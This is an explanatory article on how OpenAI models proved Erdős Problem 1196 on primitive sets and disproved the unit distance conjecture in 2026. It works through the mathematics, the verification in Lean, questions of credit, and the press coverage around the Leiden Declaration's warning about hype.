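# The AI mathematics announcements of early 2026 and the Leiden Declaration's warning on hype

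## What were the two announcements, and what does a reader need to know first?

In the spring of 2026, artificial intelligence systems from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, settled two of the many open problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind. An amateur announced the first result and OpenAI announced the second. Soon afterwards, a group of academics published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which includes advice to policymakers under the heading "Don't believe the hype". Much of the press presented the declaration as the mathematicians' reply to the announcements.

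In mid-April, Liam Price, a 23-year-old in England with no advanced training in mathematics, gave one of Erdős's problems to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and posted the answer on a website devoted to such problems. The answer proved a 1966 conjecture, listed on the site as Problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The news reached a wide public on 24 April with Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model, unavailable to the public, had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. The Leiden Declaration followed on 2 June. Sixteen people, most of them mathematicians and computer scientists, drafted it, and the International Mathematical Union, the world body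 for mathematics, endorsed it.

Both AI systems were large language models, which generate text piece by piece from patterns in an enormous body of writing. They were also reasoning models, which means they had further training to write out their working at length before answering. In this working, called the "chain of thought", a model can try an approach, find a fault in it and start on another. A longer run on a hard problem takes more computing.

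The June press coverage treated the three events as one story. The clearest case is Tangermann's article in the online magazine Futurism, *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*, which opens with Price, moves on to OpenAI and then introduces the Declaration as "perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet". Tangermann writes that Price made headlines "by claiming" to have used ChatGPT and that OpenAI "claimed" a disproof. A few paragraphs later, an Oxford computer scientist warns about AI arguments that look right but are wrong. A reader could easily conclude that the two proofs were in doubt. MSN carried the same headline, according to Leiden University's (2026) list of coverage.

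Both results are correct. Specialists have checked the arguments, and each result has also passed a line-by-line check by computer. People disagree about credit, disclosure, how much the results matter, what they show about AI in general, and whether the announcements prompted the Declaration. Michael Harris, one of the Declaration's sixteen authors, calls it and the OpenAI release two independent events. Harris (2026), in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, adds that nearly every news story he and his co-authors collected mentioned OpenAI's result, and that nearly all of those led with it.

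### Erdős problems and why AI developers use them

Erdős spent much of his life travelling between collaborators, and he posed questions in more than 1,000 papers as well as in letters and lectures. He often offered money for solutions, from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for a problem he thought hard or important, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions for his own use and put the list online as erdosproblems.com. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (2026) reports that the site's database held 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, with 576 resolved and 645 open.

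An "open" problem on this list may be a famous obstacle or a question that nobody has looked at since Erdős wrote it down. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who keeps a public tally of AI contributions to the list, says the problems range in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Some had already been solved, but the solutions had been forgotten. On Christmas morning 2025, Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what the pair took to be the first fully autonomous AI solution of an Erdős problem, number 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in a 1977 paper. By one count in Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

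Successes of this kind led some people to conclude that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. Bloom responded on 16 April with a blog post, "Top 10 Erdős Problems", which included the unit distance problem. Erdős first offered money for it in 1982, and by 1995 the prize was $500 for a proof or disproof. This history comes from *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper in which nine outside mathematicians simplify and assess OpenAI's proof.

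The list suits a company that wants to find out what its models can do. A truly open problem has no published answer that a model may have absorbed in training, unlike textbook and competition problems. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do comparatively well. They also range from easy to very hard, so a model of uneven ability will solve some and fail at others. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had himself tried to prove the conjecture in Problem 1196, told Quanta Magazine that the AI laboratories saw Bloom's single collection as a ready-made benchmark. Google DeepMind used it as one in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which reports that an AI agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

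That study reported its failures along with its successes, which most announcements do not. From a single solved problem, a reader cannot tell how many others the model attempted, how much computing it used or how much help it had. Tao said in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that evidence of this sort had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". The research group Epoch AI tried to supply such conditions in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August, and each model got one attempt at each of them on a budget of $300. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in the first round and the other four models scored zero. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a mass release of proofs by OpenAI.

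### Proofs, counterexamples and rates of growth

A conjecture is a statement that somebody has good reason to believe but nobody has proved. A proof derives it step by step from what mathematicians already accept. A disproof can be much shorter, because one counterexample may be enough. For example, the number 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. Price's result was a proof, and OpenAI's was a disproof that used a construction.

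The difference mattered a good deal to Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal and one of the nine authors of the companion paper. Gowers misheard the first news from OpenAI as a *proof* of the unit distance conjecture, and spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. Learning the next morning that it was a disproof "came as a big relief". A proof seemed to call for a major new idea, whereas one could imagine a machine hitting on a counterexample by trying a great many things and getting lucky. (Gowers added that this was only something one could imagine, and made no claim that it had happened that way.)

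A single arrangement of points could not have settled the unit distance conjecture, though, because the conjecture is about how fast the number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart can grow with n, the number of points in the plane. Points spaced 1 apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives a little under 2n. Any such count can be written as a power of n, and the exponent measures how fast the count grows. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 points and 180 pairs, which is about n^1.13. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid has a million points and 1,998,000 pairs, which is about n^1.05. The exponent approaches 1 as the grid gets larger.

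Erdős conjectured that the same thing happens no matter how cleverly one places the points. In symbols, the largest possible number of unit pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. This means that for any fixed δ above 0, however small, the count must stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. An exponent of 1.13 at n = 100 is therefore consistent with the conjecture, as is a large exponent at any other particular n.

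Refuting the conjecture requires an infinite family of ever larger arrangements whose exponents all stay above some fixed number greater than 1. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, writes the condition out in full for a computer proof checker: there is a δ above 0 such that for every N, some set of n points, with n at least N, has at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs. OpenAI's model produced such a family. Any positive δ is enough for the refutation. A worked example in the companion paper gives a δ of roughly 6 × 10^−38, and Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised it to 0.014 almost at once.

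An exponent of 1.014 makes little difference for any number of points one could draw. The extra factor, n^0.014, is about 1.2 for a million points. For n = 10^100, far more points than there are atoms in the observable universe, it is only about 25, but it grows without limit as n increases.

Erdős's own best arrangement, a rescaled square grid, has exponent 1 + C/log log n for some constant C. If C is 1, for illustration, the extra exponent at n = 10^100 is about 0.18, so the old formula gives a far larger count than the new one. The extra exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, but so slowly that it drops below the new construction's 0.014 only when n has more than 10^30 digits. Beyond that point the new construction gives the larger count, by a growing margin. The conjecture is about what happens as n goes to infinity, so the disproof is complete even though nobody will ever draw a picture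 that shows the new construction ahead.

### How a mathematical result becomes accepted

Mathematicians usually publish in stages. An author first posts a preprint, a full paper not yet reviewed by a journal, most often on the free server arXiv. Specialists read it, send questions and look for gaps, and for a result that people care about, much of the checking happens this way. The author also submits the paper to a journal, whose editor asks one or more experts, called referees, to report on whether it is right, new and interesting. This process, peer review, is slower than the informal reading and less thorough than outsiders tend to assume. Referees are unpaid, and Buzzard, in *Where is mathematics going?*, cites the maxim that it is "not the job of the referee to check all the details". Machine-written papers have added to their load. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming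 mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that referees were already overstretched and that a mistake in a convincing AI argument can take a long time to catch.

Lean offers another kind of assurance. It is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out a proof so explicitly that a computer can check every step. The result is called a formalization. Barreto obtained one for Problem 1196 with software from the start-up Math, Inc. In May, Castelvecchi still described this as a rare case, because much of mathematics was hard to express in Lean. The unit distance proof had no formalization when OpenAI announced it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that he asked about this immediately and heard of one within a week. Others followed, including plby's Lean version of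 the model's original proof in *Erdos90* and another, 14,831 lines long, in *Beyond the Library* (2026).

A formalization can still rest on assumptions. The formalization in *Beyond the Library* assumes two theorems from the earlier literature, and its authors compared the wording of both with the sources by hand. A more serious weakness is that the formal statement may differ from what mathematicians meant. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement as typed, so it can certify the wrong theorem. When OpenAI released 372 results at once in October 2026, 42% came with complete Lean certificates, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is a small worry for the unit distance conjecture, because its formal statement is only a few lines long and a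 reader can compare it with Erdős's question. Lean cannot check whether a theorem is new or worth having.

A company writes a press release for the public, chooses the claims and quotations, and need not include a proof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. OpenAI's post of 20 May was also a press release, but it linked to the full proof and the companion paper, and OpenAI had asked outside specialists to check the argument before it went public.

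## What did ChatGPT prove for Liam Price, and who did which part?

Problem 1196 is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21} or the set of all primes. The Erdős sum of a primitive set is the total of 1/(a log a) over all its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. It is about 0.91 for {2, 5, 9, 21} and about 1.64 for the primes. The same sum over all whole numbers above 1 is infinite, but Erdős proved in 1935 that no primitive set has a sum above a certain fixed number. He later conjectured that the primes have the largest sum, and Lichtman (2022) proved it in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*.

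The 1966 conjecture, which Erdős made with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, is that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the set's Erdős sum is at most 1 + o(1) as x grows. In other words, for any number above 1, even 1.0001, every primitive set of sufficiently large numbers has an Erdős sum below that number.

Erdős's methods of 1935 give an upper bound of e^γ, about 1.781, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Lichtman's 2022 paper lowered the bound to about 1.399. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof lowers it to 1 + O(1/log x), so the excess over 1 is at most a fixed multiple of 1/log x. This is slightly stronger than the conjecture, because it includes a rate. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer active on Bloom's site, later used GPT to show that the multiple is essentially γ. For numbers above a million, the main part of the excess is then about 0.04.

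### Why the limit is 1

The primes above a million score only about 0.07, far below the limit of 1, and the score of the primes above x falls to zero as x grows. Other sets of large numbers score much higher. One example is the set of all numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. No member of this set divides another, because multiplying a number by a whole number above 1 gives it more prime factors. The smallest member is 2^k, so for k = 20 the whole set lies above a million.

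For large k this set scores very nearly 1, as a rough calculation shows. If u = log log t, the share of whole numbers near t with exactly k prime factors is about e^(−u) u^(k−1)/(k−1)!. The derivative of u is 1/(t log t), the term that t adds to an Erdős sum. The set's score is therefore about the integral of e^(−u) u^(k−1)/(k−1)! from u = 0 to infinity, which is exactly 1 for every k. Lichtman gave the rigorous version in 2020, and Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196* also credits Ofir Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Mo Dick Wong with a precise estimate of how fast the score approaches 1. Sets of this kind exist beyond any x, so no limit below 1 could be correct.

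### A random walk down the divisors

The model's proof uses the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. Its value Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p (p, p², p³ and so on), and zero otherwise. Adding Λ(q) over all the divisors q of a number n gives log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2 and 4 each contribute log 2, the divisor 3 contributes log 3, and the rest contribute nothing, for a total of log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The identity restates the fact that every number factors into primes in exactly one way.

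Since the values add up to log n, the fractions Λ(q)/log n add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. They define a random walk that moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n and continues in the same way until it reaches 1. From 12, the walk goes to 6 with probability 0.279 (dividing by 2), to 3 with probability 0.279 (dividing by 4) and to 4 with probability 0.442 (dividing by 3). This is a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the current position.

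Each number on the walk divides all the numbers before it, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. For the primitive set {2, 3}, for example, a walk starting from 12 visits 2 with probability 0.392 and 3 with probability 0.387, for a total of 0.779. The remaining 0.221 is the probability of the route 12, 4, 1, which visits neither.

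To turn this into a bound on Erdős sums, we need a collection of walks that visits each large number a with a weight close to 1/(a log a). The argument is shortest if we think of a fluid flowing down from each number to its divisors. This version appears in the discussion thread on Bloom's page and in a later paper.

Suppose an amount 1/(m log m) of fluid leaves each number m, split among smaller numbers in the proportions of the random walk. The pipe from nq down to n then carries Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)). The outflow from n is exactly 1/(n log n), by the identity for Λ. The inflow from all the multiples of n is 1/n times the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)) over all q. A nineteenth-century theorem of Franz Mertens gives the sum of Λ(q)/q up to any t as log t, with a bounded error. We can therefore approximate the sum over q by the integral of 1/(t log²(nt)) from t = 1 to infinity, which is 1/log n. The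 inflow is then also 1/(n log n), apart from an error of order 1/(n log² n), so inflow and outflow almost balance at each number.

Now let A be a primitive set whose members are all at least x. We can assume A is finite, because a bound that holds for every finite subset also holds for the whole set. Let D be the set of all numbers that are at least x and divide some member of A. The small imbalances over D add up to order 1/log x, so the fluid entering D from outside equals the fluid leaving it, up to an error of that size.

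Every member a of A receives all its fluid from outside D. If D contained a multiple aq with q > 1, that multiple would divide some member b of A. Then a would also divide b, which is impossible in a primitive set. The total flow into D is therefore at least the Erdős sum of A, up to an error of order 1/log x.

Fluid can leave D only by dropping below x, because every divisor of a number in D is also in D if it is at least x. The outflow from D is therefore at most the total flow from numbers at or above x to numbers below x. Each m below x receives about 1/(m log x) from numbers at or above x, by the same integral as before but starting at t = x/m. The sum of 1/m over all m below x is about log x, so this total is about 1, with an error of order 1/log x. The Erdős sum of A is thus at most 1 + O(1/log x), which proves the conjecture.

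### The step that had held up earlier work

Every step of this argument was within reach in 1966. Mertens's theorem and the von Mangoldt function were old by then, and combinatorialists were already using random paths in a similar way. That year, David Lubell published a short proof of Emanuel Sperner's theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. His proof amounts to building the full set one element at a time in random order and observing that this path meets the family at most once.

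Earlier work on primitive sets had in effect also used a walk, but without randomness. Each step divides the current number by its largest prime factor, so a walk starting at 12 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Tao, in his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026), calls this the Mertens chain and, in hindsight, finds it in much of the literature.

This walk loses a factor of e^γ. If we run it in reverse, upward from 1, it visits n with probability about e^(−γ)/(n log P(n)), where P(n) is the largest prime factor of n. Since P(n) is at most n, this probability is at least about e^(−γ)/(n log n). The visiting probabilities for a primitive set add up to at most 1, so its Erdős sum is at most about e^γ, or 1.781. The lower bound on the probability is loose when P(n) is much smaller than n.

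Better estimates alone could not have lowered the argument's limit to 1. The argument uses only one property of the set A, that it meets each largest-prime walk at most once, and some sets that are not primitive also have this property. For example, {3, 6} does, because the walk from 6 goes to 2 and misses 3. For the wider class of all sets with this property, the best possible limit is e^γ, which is greater than 1.

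Lichtman got past 1.781 by bringing in the second-largest prime factor. In the thread on Bloom's page, he says he had long thought of extending this to the k largest prime factors, which led to an optimization problem over k-dimensional integrals that looked very complicated. He had occasionally asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about it, with mixed results for small k. He wrote that it was satisfying to see the new approach cut this "Gordian knot".

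The specialists took a while to settle on what exactly had gone wrong in earlier attempts. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In the thread, he first identified the wrong turn as moving the problem into a continuous setting. Another participant objected that Erdős's original argument was not continuous and that Lichtman's did not seem to be either. Tao then said that the older methods kept track of a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one takes account of all its prime factors. Castelvecchi gives a different explanation, that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability, while GPT kept to the original language. Tao's second explanation seems the most useful, because it shows where the factor e^γ came from and why it went away.

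### From one prompt to an eight-author paper

Price entered the problem into ChatGPT on Monday 13 April. He told Scientific American that he did not know what the problem was and was just giving Erdős problems to the AI, as he sometimes did. GPT-5.4 Pro worked for about 80 minutes and took another 30 to write the result up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price usually works in several rounds, giving a proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check until the answer looks sound, but this solution came from a single prompt.

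Castelvecchi writes that Price has no formal training in mathematics and has yet to attend university, while Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college and left before finishing. Both may be right, since "college" in England often means a school for 16- to 18-year-olds. Price and Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate, had already been giving ChatGPT batches of Erdős problems since December. They had found that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier. An AI researcher who liked their work had bought each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription.

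Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the proofs he obtains. He sent this one to Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. The Lean version, which Barreto obtained with Math, Inc.'s program Gauss, confirmed that the theorem was true, but people still had to understand the text. Lichtman told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that it took an expert to sift through it and work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof to bring out the main idea. A commenter in the thread complained that AI-written proofs, including this one, cover routine steps at length without emphasizing the original ones.

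On 4 May, three weeks after Price's prompt, Tao announced a paper on the proof and its consequences. Its eight authors are Boris Alexeev, Barreto, Yanyang Li, Lichtman, Price, Jibran Iqbal Shah, Quanyu Tang and Tao. The group was not wholly independent of the model's developer, since Alexeev lists OpenAI as his affiliation and The Decoder reported in its first story on the proof that Barreto expected to join the company soon. But it also includes Lichtman, the person who knew the problem best, who had spent years looking for a proof and had no reason to be lenient about this one.

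The paper ends with an unusually specific disclosure. It attributes the first proof of the conjecture to an "autonomous run" of GPT-5.4 Pro, meaning that nobody gave the model mathematical help once it had the problem, and links to the conversation. Other results combined human and AI work, and for one of them the disclosure describes in some detail who did what. The authors also used ChatGPT for literature searches, proofreading, numerical experiments and some of the figures. They wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves, starting from the AI versions where that was useful.

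In his blog post, Tao divides solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting a proof means explaining the argument and connecting it to earlier and possible future work. He writes that AI tools made the first two stages very fast in this case, while digestion remained slow and needed experts. According to Tao, the technique based on Markov chains came from the AI's solution, but the paper develops it more systematically, in a slightly different notation and framework.

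### Was the model lucky?

Price's public conversation with ChatGPT includes a summary of the chain of thought, but not the full text. People in the thread read it closely. Early on, the model took up the idea of controlling a primitive set with a random chain, as in Lubell's proof. Halfway through, it dropped this, tried quite different approaches and at one point searched for counterexamples. It then returned to the random chain, with weights closer to those of the old largest-prime walk. The von Mangoldt function, on which the finished proof depends, does not appear in the summary. A computer scientist in the thread had the model questioned about its own working, but this did not recover the missing step either. Such later explanations are weak evidence of how a model found something.

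Tao tried neighbouring random walks and found that several do not lead directly to a proof, because their natural weights depend on how a number factors and no longer match 1/(n log n). In that sense, he wrote, the model had been "lucky" to find the one approach that worked. People had also been running thousands of copies of such models on Erdős problems and reporting mostly the successes. One commenter suggested that there might be no strategy behind the proof, only many attempts, and proposed running the model on the problem again with a promise to publish the result either way.

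Arb Research sent Tao ten new runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, in which the model had been asked not to search the internet. Eight produced a claimed proof, in 38 to 67 minutes. The other two found none, and one stopped after two minutes, possibly because of a fault. On a quick reading, Tao found that almost all the runs used a random chain and that none exploited the von Mangoldt walk. He concluded that the problem could be approached in several natural ways and was "actually quite tractable" for anyone who did not start from the method in the literature.

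Two of the runs built their chain from a set of random clocks, one series for each prime. Later analysis in the thread showed that this is the von Mangoldt walk in another form, with the steps taken at random times. The construction gives a neat proof. For each s above 1, it uses a random number that equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s) n^s), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. These numbers can be chosen together so that, as s increases, they form a single chain in which each number divides the ones before it. The probability that this chain ever visits n is the integral of log n/(ζ(s) n^s) over all s above 1, which is very close to 1/(n log n) for large n. The chain contains at most one member of a primitive set, so the probabilities of visiting the set's members add up to at most 1, and the conjecture follows.

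Price's result is hard to dismiss as a fluke, because the ten runs show that the same model could solve this problem most of the time in a single attempt of about an hour. But Arb Research chose the problem because the model had already solved it, so the runs can't be used to estimate how often the model would succeed on the rest of Bloom's list. The result also indicates that Lichtman and others, who had worked on the problem for years, were held back more by their habitual approach than by a lack of technique.

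### What the method has produced since

The most direct consequence is Problem 1217, another 1966 conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi. It is about chains, in which each number divides the next, so it is in a sense the opposite of Problem 1196. Suppose the members of a set A up to x have an Erdős sum of about Δ log log x, for some positive Δ and infinitely many x. The conjecture was that A then contains an infinite chain with at least about Δ log log x members up to x, again for infinitely many x. The new walk is nearly enough to prove this. It starts at 1, runs upward and visits each n with probability close to 1/(n log n). The average number of visits to A up to x is therefore about Δ log log x, and some walks must make at least that many. A further argument shows that a single walk does so for infinitely many x. GPT-5.4 Pro proved this conjecture in an autonomous run as well.

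The method also gives a short proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem that the primes have the highest Erdős sum. That theorem had taken him about four years. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that he started on it in 2018, as an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and that in 2019 he and his adviser, Carl Pomerance, had reached a limit of about 1.78. The new proof uses an adjusted random walk that always stops at a prime and never jumps over the primes to 1. When this walk is run upward, starting at each prime p with weight 1/(p log p), it visits every number n with weight exactly 1/(n log n). Since the walk meets a primitive set at most once, the set's score cannot exceed the total starting weight, which is the score of the primes. For this proof, the people supplied the downward walk and suggested the two main inequalities, and GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the rest.

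In 2013, William Banks and Greg Martin went further. They considered primitive sets of numbers that are built from a given set of primes and have at least k prime factors each, and conjectured that the numbers with exactly k score highest. This can fail if 2 is among the primes, but the eight authors proved it for odd numbers, with some help from an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro. They also proved that a primitive set of even numbers scores at most 1/(2 log 2), about 0.72, which is the score of 2 by itself.

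Others have taken up the idea. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 Pro and a similar walk to solve Problem 858, about sets that satisfy a weaker condition than being primitive. The solution note posted under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858* says the solution came from a messy exchange with several copies of the model, after a single prompt had failed. Will Sawin and Gorodetsky found versions of some of the results for polynomials and permutations. The random clocks have led to new proofs of weak forms of several classical theorems about the prime factors of a typical large number. Tao sees this as the beginning of a theory in which a number grows or shrinks by one prime, or prime power, at a time.

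The walk can jump over sets, as in the route from 12 to 4 to 1, so many applications of the method need a special repair. The paper also names a question of Erdős that the method does not cover, about sets of real numbers that are only approximately primitive, because real numbers have no network of divisors for a walk to follow. The paper was released early because of the public interest, with two of its six main theorems formalized in Lean and much of the checking still to be done.

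### How the press told it

The first reports were cautious. The Decoder used "reportedly" in its headline and "apparently" in its first sentence, and noted that formal verification was under way. Scientific American's headline credited an amateur with the solution "by asking AI", which is a fair summary, and its article described the parts that Barreto, Lichtman and Tao played. Its subtitle's phrase "a method no human had thought of" needs some qualification. As the article explains, the formula was well known in related parts of mathematics, and its application to this type of question was new.

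Headlines differed on who had done the work. heise online's *Creative solution* carried the subtitle "AI solves 60-year-old Erdős problem" and named Price only in the body text, which gives the new bound correctly and credits GPT-5.4 Pro with the Markov chain approach. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reported that Price had given the model the problem statement "without other information". It also wrongly placed him in the United States and misnamed primitive sets "prime sets".

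Later stories focused on the contrast between the professional and the amateur. BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma* described how Lichtman had worked on a puzzle for seven years before an amateur solved it, and how he received the answer in an unexpected email. The French site Linternaute used almost the same headline on 30 September, and added in the summary below it that the amateur had help from artificial intelligence. The contrast is real, but it leaves out that Lichtman had proved the better-known conjecture about the primes in that time and held the record on this one. It also suggests that Price was a rival who outdid Lichtman, although Price did not know the problem's history and needed Lichtman and others to explain what the model had written.

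By contrast, the phrase "by claiming" in Tangermann's Futurism article understates the proof's status, though it would have been fair in mid-April. By 1 June, the day before the Leiden Declaration appeared, Bloom's page listed the problem as proved and verified in Lean, and the paper by Tao, Lichtman and their co-authors had been public for about four weeks.

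## What did OpenAI's model prove about unit distances?

The problem OpenAI's model settled was much better known than the one Price gave to ChatGPT. Erdős raised it in a 1946 article in the *American Mathematical Monthly* and returned to it for decades. In their standard book of open problems, Peter Brass, William Moser and János Pach call it "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry". The $500 prize had started at $300. Erdős believed the conjecture, but Alon and colleagues point out that he expected it to be "very difficult to prove" if true.

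Erdős initially used a rescaled square grid to obtain n^(1+c/log log n) pairs of points at distance 1, for some constant c > 0. He also showed that n points can never have more than about n^(3/2) such pairs. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two points of the set share at most two neighbours at distance 1. Nobody substantially improved the grid's lower bound for the next 80 years.

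Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the upper bound to a multiple of n^(4/3) in 1984, and it has stayed there. László Székely later found a much shorter proof, which Senger (2026) retells in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. The proof starts with a circle of radius 1 around every point. The points of the set cut these circles into arcs, and there are twice as many arcs as unit pairs, since each member of a pair lies on the other's circle. The points and arcs form the nodes and edges of a network. Two circles cross at most twice, so the drawing has at most n(n − 1) crossings. Any drawing of a network with n nodes and E edges has at least E³/(100n²) crossings if E is more than 4n. Hence E³ is at most 100n⁴, and E is at most about 4.6 n^(4/3).

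This argument is hard to improve because it makes little use of the shape of a circle. Tao gives an example in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, 2026). Suppose two points count as a pair when the second is a steps across and a² steps up from the first, so that a parabola replaces the circle. A rectangular grid about n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high then has about n^(4/3) pairs, which matches the bound. Any improvement for ordinary distances would therefore have to use a property of circles that parabolas don't share.

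Still, most people expected that no arrangement could do much better than Erdős's grid. For most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved that n points have at most about n log n unit pairs. Progress on the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have, also supported this expectation. Bill Gasarch contrasts the two problems in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Mathematicians made steady progress on distinct distances for decades, until Larry Guth and Nets Katz almost completely solved the problem in 2011. The unit distance conjecture would have implied their result, because if no distance can occur more than n^(1+o(1)) times, then the roughly n²/2 pairs must have at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Gowers took their success as a sign that the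 unit distance conjecture would eventually be proved too. He had thought about the conjecture a little, but had never considered trying to disprove it.

### The square grid and sums of two squares

In a 100 by 100 grid of points with spacing 1, a point well inside the grid has four others at distance 1. It has eight at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and those points are 1 step away along one axis and 2 along the other, in either direction. It has 16 at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

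| Distance | Sums of two squares | Neighbours of an inner point | Pairs in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0² + 1² | 4 | 19,800 |
| √5 | 1² + 2² | 8 | 38,808 |
| √65 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 16 | 72,144 |
| √1105 | four ways | 32 | 98,176 |
| √5525 | six ways | 48 | 54,976 |

Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all 72,144 of those pairs at distance exactly 1. OpenAI's picture of the old construction shows this √65 grid, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*. The shrunken grid has a spacing of 0.124, so many of its points are much closer together than 1, but only pairs at distance exactly 1 count.

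The trick works less well when the distance is too long for the grid. The distance in the last row of the table, √5525, is about 74, and in a grid 100 points wide most steps of that length lead outside. The best distance is short compared with the grid, and its square can be written as a sum of two squares in many ways.

If m is a product of t different primes that each leave remainder 1 on division by 4, there are 4 × 2^t steps of length √m. The product of the first t such primes grows roughly like t^t, and in a grid of n points m can be at most some fraction of n, so t can be about log n/log log n. Each point then has about 2^t neighbours, which is n^(log 2/log log n). This is Erdős's bound, with c as close as one likes to log 2, about 0.69.

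### The same count with complex numbers

A complex number a+bi, where i is the square root of −1, corresponds to the point (a, b) in the plane. Its absolute value is its distance from 0, and the absolute value of a product is the product of the absolute values. Its conjugate, a−bi, is its reflection across the horizontal axis, and the product of the two is a² + b². If a and b are whole numbers, a+bi is a Gaussian integer. The Gaussian integers form a square grid, and they factor into primes in essentially one way, as ordinary whole numbers do.

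Some ordinary primes factor further in the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2+i)(2−i) and 13 = (3+2i)(3−2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a Gaussian integer of absolute value √65. (2+i)(3+2i) is 4+7i, and (2+i)(3−2i) is 8−i, which correspond to the two sums of squares 65 = 4² + 7² and 65 = 8² + 1². The other two choices give mirror images of these, and repeatedly multiplying by i rotates each of the four results by 90° at a time, so there are 16 in all. Each further prime that splits in this way doubles the number of choices.

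Dividing a factor by its conjugate makes the rescaling unnecessary. The number (2+i)/(2−i) = (3+4i)/5 has absolute value 1 because 2+i and 2−i have the same absolute value. In a grid of spacing 1/5, moving 3 steps across and 4 up therefore covers a distance of exactly 1. The new proof depends on finding a huge supply of such numbers with a common denominator.

### Number fields of growing degree

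The Gaussian integers belong to the number field of all numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions. This field has degree 2 because two fractions specify each member. Adding √5 gives a field of degree 4, whose members have the form a + bi + c√5 + di√5. In a field of degree 2f, a prime can split into as many as 2f factors, or f conjugate pairs.

A rough calculation in Tao's post shows why this helps. Suppose a prime of size about T splits into f conjugate pairs. Each pair offers a choice of two factors, so using the prime multiplies the number of unit steps by 2^f and the number of points needed by about T^f. The gain in the exponent is therefore about log 2/log T, whatever f is. If the field is fixed, larger point sets need more primes, so T has to grow with n and the gain shrinks to zero. Letting the degree grow instead means the same few primes work for point sets of every size, so the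 gain stays constant.

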